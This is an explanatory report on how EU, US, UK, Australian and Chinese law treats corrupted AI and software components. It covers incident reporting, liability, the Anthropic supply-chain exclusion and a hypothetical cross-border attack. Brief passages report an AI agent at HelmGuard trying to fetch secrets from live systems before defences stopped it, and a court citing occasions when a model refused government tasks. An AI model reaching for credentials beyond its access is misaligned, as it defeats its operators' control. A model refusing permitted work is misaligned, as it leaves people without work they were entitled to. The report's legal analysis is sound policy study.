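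Makers of the largest general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. Article 55 requires them to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment, this gives:

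6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22

That is about a five-hundredth of the threshold, so many open models that a retailer might download fall below it. Their makers still have to publish a summary of the training data. They would normally also have to give technical documentation to companies that build on the model, but open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*.

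Fine-tuning is unlikely to make the retailer a model provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally counts as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

### Reporting a corrupted product

The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether or not they involve AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Before then, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026).

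The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later. It files all three through a website run by ENISA, which passes them to a national response team. It must also tell affected users.

TechTarget counts introducing malicious code into a product as a severe incident, and the second attack on LiteLLM, on 21 October 2026, seems to fit. LiteLLM received Lidor Machluf's report at 12:06 UTC. If the Act applied and the company became aware of the attack then, its early warning was due by 12:06 UTC the next day.

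Whether the Act applied is less certain. It covers products supplied in the course of a business, which would include LiteLLM's paid edition if it had EU customers. But LiteLLM said the attack didn't affect paying customers, so the duty may depend on whether the free edition also counts as part of the business. Manufacturers file these reports confidentially, so outsiders can't easily check whether LiteLLM sent one.

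The Act's main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check the outside components they use, including free ones, and report any flaw they find to whoever maintains the component. They must also keep a bill of materials, though they don't have to publish it. It needs to cover only top-level dependencies, so it could leave out every transitive package.

A volunteer who gives software away outside any business has no duties under the Act. A registry doesn't take on duties just by hosting other people's packages. A hosted model is mostly outside the Act unless it forms part of a product, such as a desktop application that can't work without it. It is less clear whether the Act covers a downloadable model, since it defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

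The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities. The better-supported start date for their reporting duties is 11 December 2027, given in ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*. TechTarget gives September 2026, but the Act brings forward only the manufacturers' reporting duties, not the article on stewards.

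### Suppliers to essential services

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of important services, takes effect through national laws. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing, and requires them to manage the risks from their direct suppliers. A hospital that uses an AI assistant would have to consider how the vendor develops its software. The vendor may have no duties of its own under NIS2, but the hospital will probably include security requirements in their contract.

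Ordinary furniture retail isn't on the list. A retailer that also runs an online marketplace for other sellers could have duties if it is large enough.

France has been slow to adopt such duties. EU countries were supposed to adopt their laws by October 2024, but the French National Assembly approved its version only on 17 November 2026, at first reading, according to ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026). The bill still has to go to a joint committee with the Senate. It would cover more than 18,000 companies, make supply chain security an explicit duty and require an alert within 24 hours of a major incident. Fines could reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

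### Who pays for the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets a person claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The text in Lexaris' *Monitoring Gesetzessammlung* treats software, including cloud software, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* attributes that date to a recent correction of the text.

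LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) predicts that the EU's new Product Liability Directive will lead to more claims. In countries that miss the deadline for writing it into national law, victims may have to wait to use the new rules, because a person generally can't use a directive directly against a private company.

Volunteers who supply free software outside a business are exempt from liability for defects. A company that builds their software into its product is liable for the software's defects, and a hacker's contribution to the damage does not by itself remove that liability.

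The directive is less useful to victims of credential theft. It covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for work, but not purely financial loss or a breach of privacy. A customer could have a claim if malware erased their photographs, but would need to rely on another law if it copied their bank details. Businesses can't claim under the directive.

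The table shows how these laws apply to the retailer's suppliers and to the retailer itself.

| EU law | Model maker | Volunteer maintainer | Registry | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Documentation duties; security duties for the largest models | Largely exempt | No specific duty for hosting | Duties mainly for high-risk systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | If it sells software; mostly not for a hosted model alone | None | None for hosting alone | None unless it also sells software |
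| NIS2 | Possibly, if it counts as a cloud company | None | Possibly, if it also sells cloud services | Only in listed sectors |
| Product Liability Directive | Can be liable | Exempt | Usually not | Can be liable for a system it builds |

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on the security of AI components. The government relies more on the requirements it sets when it buys software, but it has loosened one of the main ones. Agencies used to need software suppliers to sign a statement that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew that rule and let each agency decide what to require, including whether to ask for a bill of materials. CISA's list of minimum elements for a bill of materials is guidance and doesn't oblige private companies to produce one.

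In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, and it includes none of the volunteers and small companies whose packages the signatories use.

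California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Tampering with a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer who found a backdoor before it hurt anyone might not have to report it under that heading. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers and requires them to report within 72 hours. Neither law would cover a small gateway company such as LiteLLM.

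Ordinary business law applies to more companies. In the United States, every state requires businesses to notify residents after certain breaches of personal data, and companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

### Excluding an AI company from government work

American law also lets officials exclude a supplier they consider a supply chain risk. In March 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used two such powers against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The dispute arose because Anthropic insisted on certain limits on how the government could use its models, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It involved no allegation that anyone had corrupted a component.

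The courts reached different results because the two laws define the risk differently. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California struck down this law's use against Anthropic and called it "unlawful retaliation".

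The other law covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld its use against Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority didn't require hostile intent. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery, the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when the model had refused government tasks.

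On that reasoning, nearly every AI supplier has the technical ability that can make it a risk, because all of them train their models and most update them. The court relied on more than that ability, so the ruling doesn't let officials exclude every supplier. But it leaves officials a lot of discretion, which they could use to act quickly against a supplier they suspect of planting a backdoor or to punish one for a disagreement. The majority found no connection between the order and Anthropic's public statements about AI safety.

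Contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only after the department's contracting officers direct them to in writing, according to Mondaq. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

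### The United Kingdom

The British government published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under the code, developers should publish hashes for the model components they release. Organisations that use a poorly documented model should be able to justify their choice and should test the model before relying on it. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification and then a European standard, EN 304 223, on the code. Customers can write the standard into contracts, but it is otherwise voluntary.

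The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create binding duties for cloud and other digital services, data centres and companies that manage other businesses' computer systems. They would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours, send a fuller report within 72 hours and then warn customers the incident had probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report some break-ins that did not interrupt their service, which matters because supply chain attacks usually leave the product working.

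The bill was not yet law at the start of December 2026. The House of Commons considered changes from the House of Lords on 24 November, and the Lords were due to return to it on 7 December. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported that late amendments would also let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers.

Another amendment would let the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. In *Cyber security*, Miller, of the security company HelmGuard, criticises this clause because it leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. He describes a HelmGuard agent that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. HelmGuard's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to report. HelmGuard has an interest in the subject, but a blocked attempt to steal credentials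 can still reveal a corrupted component that other organisations are using.

### Australia and China

Australia requires operators of much of its critical infrastructure to plan for supply chain hazards. It also requires many businesses to report ransom payments within 72 hours. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance on AI supply chains is voluntary, and no Australian law sets general security duties for AI suppliers.

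China has stricter reporting rules. Since 2021, companies that supply software or network equipment have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. They may not disclose unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's supplier. Public AI services must use data and models from lawful sources, and operators must report serious cyber incidents within hours.

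The Log4j flaw of 2021 showed how national reporting rules can conflict with normal open-source practice. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud found the flaw and privately told the project's volunteer maintainers, as security researchers usually recommend. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry too. Early reports help a government protect its own networks, but a government could also use them to exploit a flaw before a fix exists.

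### One attack across four countries

In a hypothetical case, a volunteer in Australia maintains a software package for handling dates, and an American non-profit runs the registry that distributes it. A furniture retailer in Belgium rents an AI model from a British provider. An attacker steals the volunteer's token and publishes a malicious version of the package, which the retailer installs. The malware copies customers' conversations and the key the retailer uses to access the model. A fraudster then uses details from one conversation to trick a Belgian customer out of €3,000.

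| Party | Law that reaches it | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer in Australia | No specific security law | Nobody |
| Registry in the US | Possibly EU rules on hosting illegal content | No general duty to warn the package's users |
| Model provider in the UK | EU and British data protection law; the AI Act | The retailer, if the provider learns of a breach of customers' data in its care |
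| Retailer in Belgium | EU data protection law | The Belgian data protection authority within 72 hours, and customers at high risk |

The retailer has the clearest duties, although it had the least to do with the stolen token. EU data protection law required it to secure customers' data, and the customer can claim compensation from it. The EU's top court has ruled that a break-in doesn't by itself prove poor security, but the company must show its precautions were adequate. A retailer with a lockfile and narrowly limited keys would find that easier to show than one that installed every new release automatically.

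The customer's claim against the others is weak. Product liability doesn't cover her financial loss, and the volunteer never promised her anything. The British provider's model worked as intended. If that model is one of the largest, the AI Act requires the provider to protect it, but not to protect the retailer's key.

Nobody in the case has a clear duty to warn the other companies that installed the package. The retailer's report goes to a data protection authority, whose job isn't to warn users of Python packages. From December 2027, a software manufacturer that found the malicious code would have to tell the volunteer, but that would help only if she still controlled her account and knew how to reach the registry.

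International reporting might close part of this gap, but governments limit whom they share information with. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that British ministers want to restrict sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Australia and the United States belong to that alliance, so an official warning could reach every country in this example, though not go directly to a maintainer's government in India or Brazil.

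### Enforcement so far

Regulators have had little time to enforce the newest laws. The European Commission gained the power to fine makers of general-purpose AI models only in August 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Cyber Resilience Act reporting starts Sept. 11 on an unfinished platform* reads the Cyber Resilience Act as allowing fines only from 11 December 2027, fifteen months after reporting became compulsory. No regulator is widely known to have fined anyone for a corrupted AI component.

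Authorities have mostly used older laws against suppliers. In 2025 Britain's data protection regulator fined Advanced, a software supplier to the National Health Service, £3.07 million over security failings that preceded a ransomware attack. That year the biotechnology company Illumina paid $9.8 million, without admitting liability, to settle claims in the United States that it had sold government agencies equipment with insecure software.

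After the SolarWinds attack, the American financial regulator, the SEC, sued the company and its head of security. A judge dismissed most of the case in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. Four other companies affected by the attack had paid about $7 million in total to settle claims that they misled investors about its effects on them, rather than claims that they failed to stop it.

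### Binding duties or voluntary standards

Supporters of binding duties argue that companies underinvest in security when others bear the losses, and that contracts and voluntary documentation haven't made up for this. In November 2026 a committee of British MPs called for an AI Safety and Security Bill, partly because Britain has no compulsory reporting of AI incidents and near misses, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

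Those who prefer voluntary standards reply that detailed rules quickly become outdated and can reward companies for doing paperwork. Miller, who thinks the British bill is too weak, also complains that most businesses check suppliers with a yearly questionnaire. No questionnaire would have revealed that LiteLLM had forgotten to revoke a key. Registries have made useful changes without a law requiring them, such as PyPI's compulsory two-factor authentication and npm's block on unapproved installation scripts.

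The case for compulsory reporting is stronger than the case for compulsory security methods. A company knows when it has published malware, and its customers need to know too. Reporting takes little effort compared with rebuilding a release pipeline, although a company that has to report the same incident to several authorities may lose time it needs for repairs. The French bill would reduce this burden by letting companies report to four authorities in one place. But nobody knows how to show that a large model has no backdoor, so a law that required this would mostly produce paperwork claiming more certainty than companies have.

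Unpaid maintainers are the hardest group to regulate without doing harm. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that an early draft of the Cyber Resilience Act could make the foundation responsible for software it gave away. Legislators later added the lighter rules for stewards. The final text exempts stewards from fines, but according to ComplexDiscovery, readers need the version corrected in July 2025 to see how far the exemption goes.

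Companies can still pass their own duties on to software maintainers who are exempt from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In January 2022, after the Log4j flaw, a large company emailed Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the free download tool curl, and demanded answers to a list of security questions within 24 hours. The company wasn't a paying customer, and curl doesn't use Log4j. The Act will require manufacturers to check their components from December 2027, which could lead to more such emails. It also helps maintainers, by requiring a manufacturer that writes a fix for a flaw in a free component to share it with whoever maintains the component.
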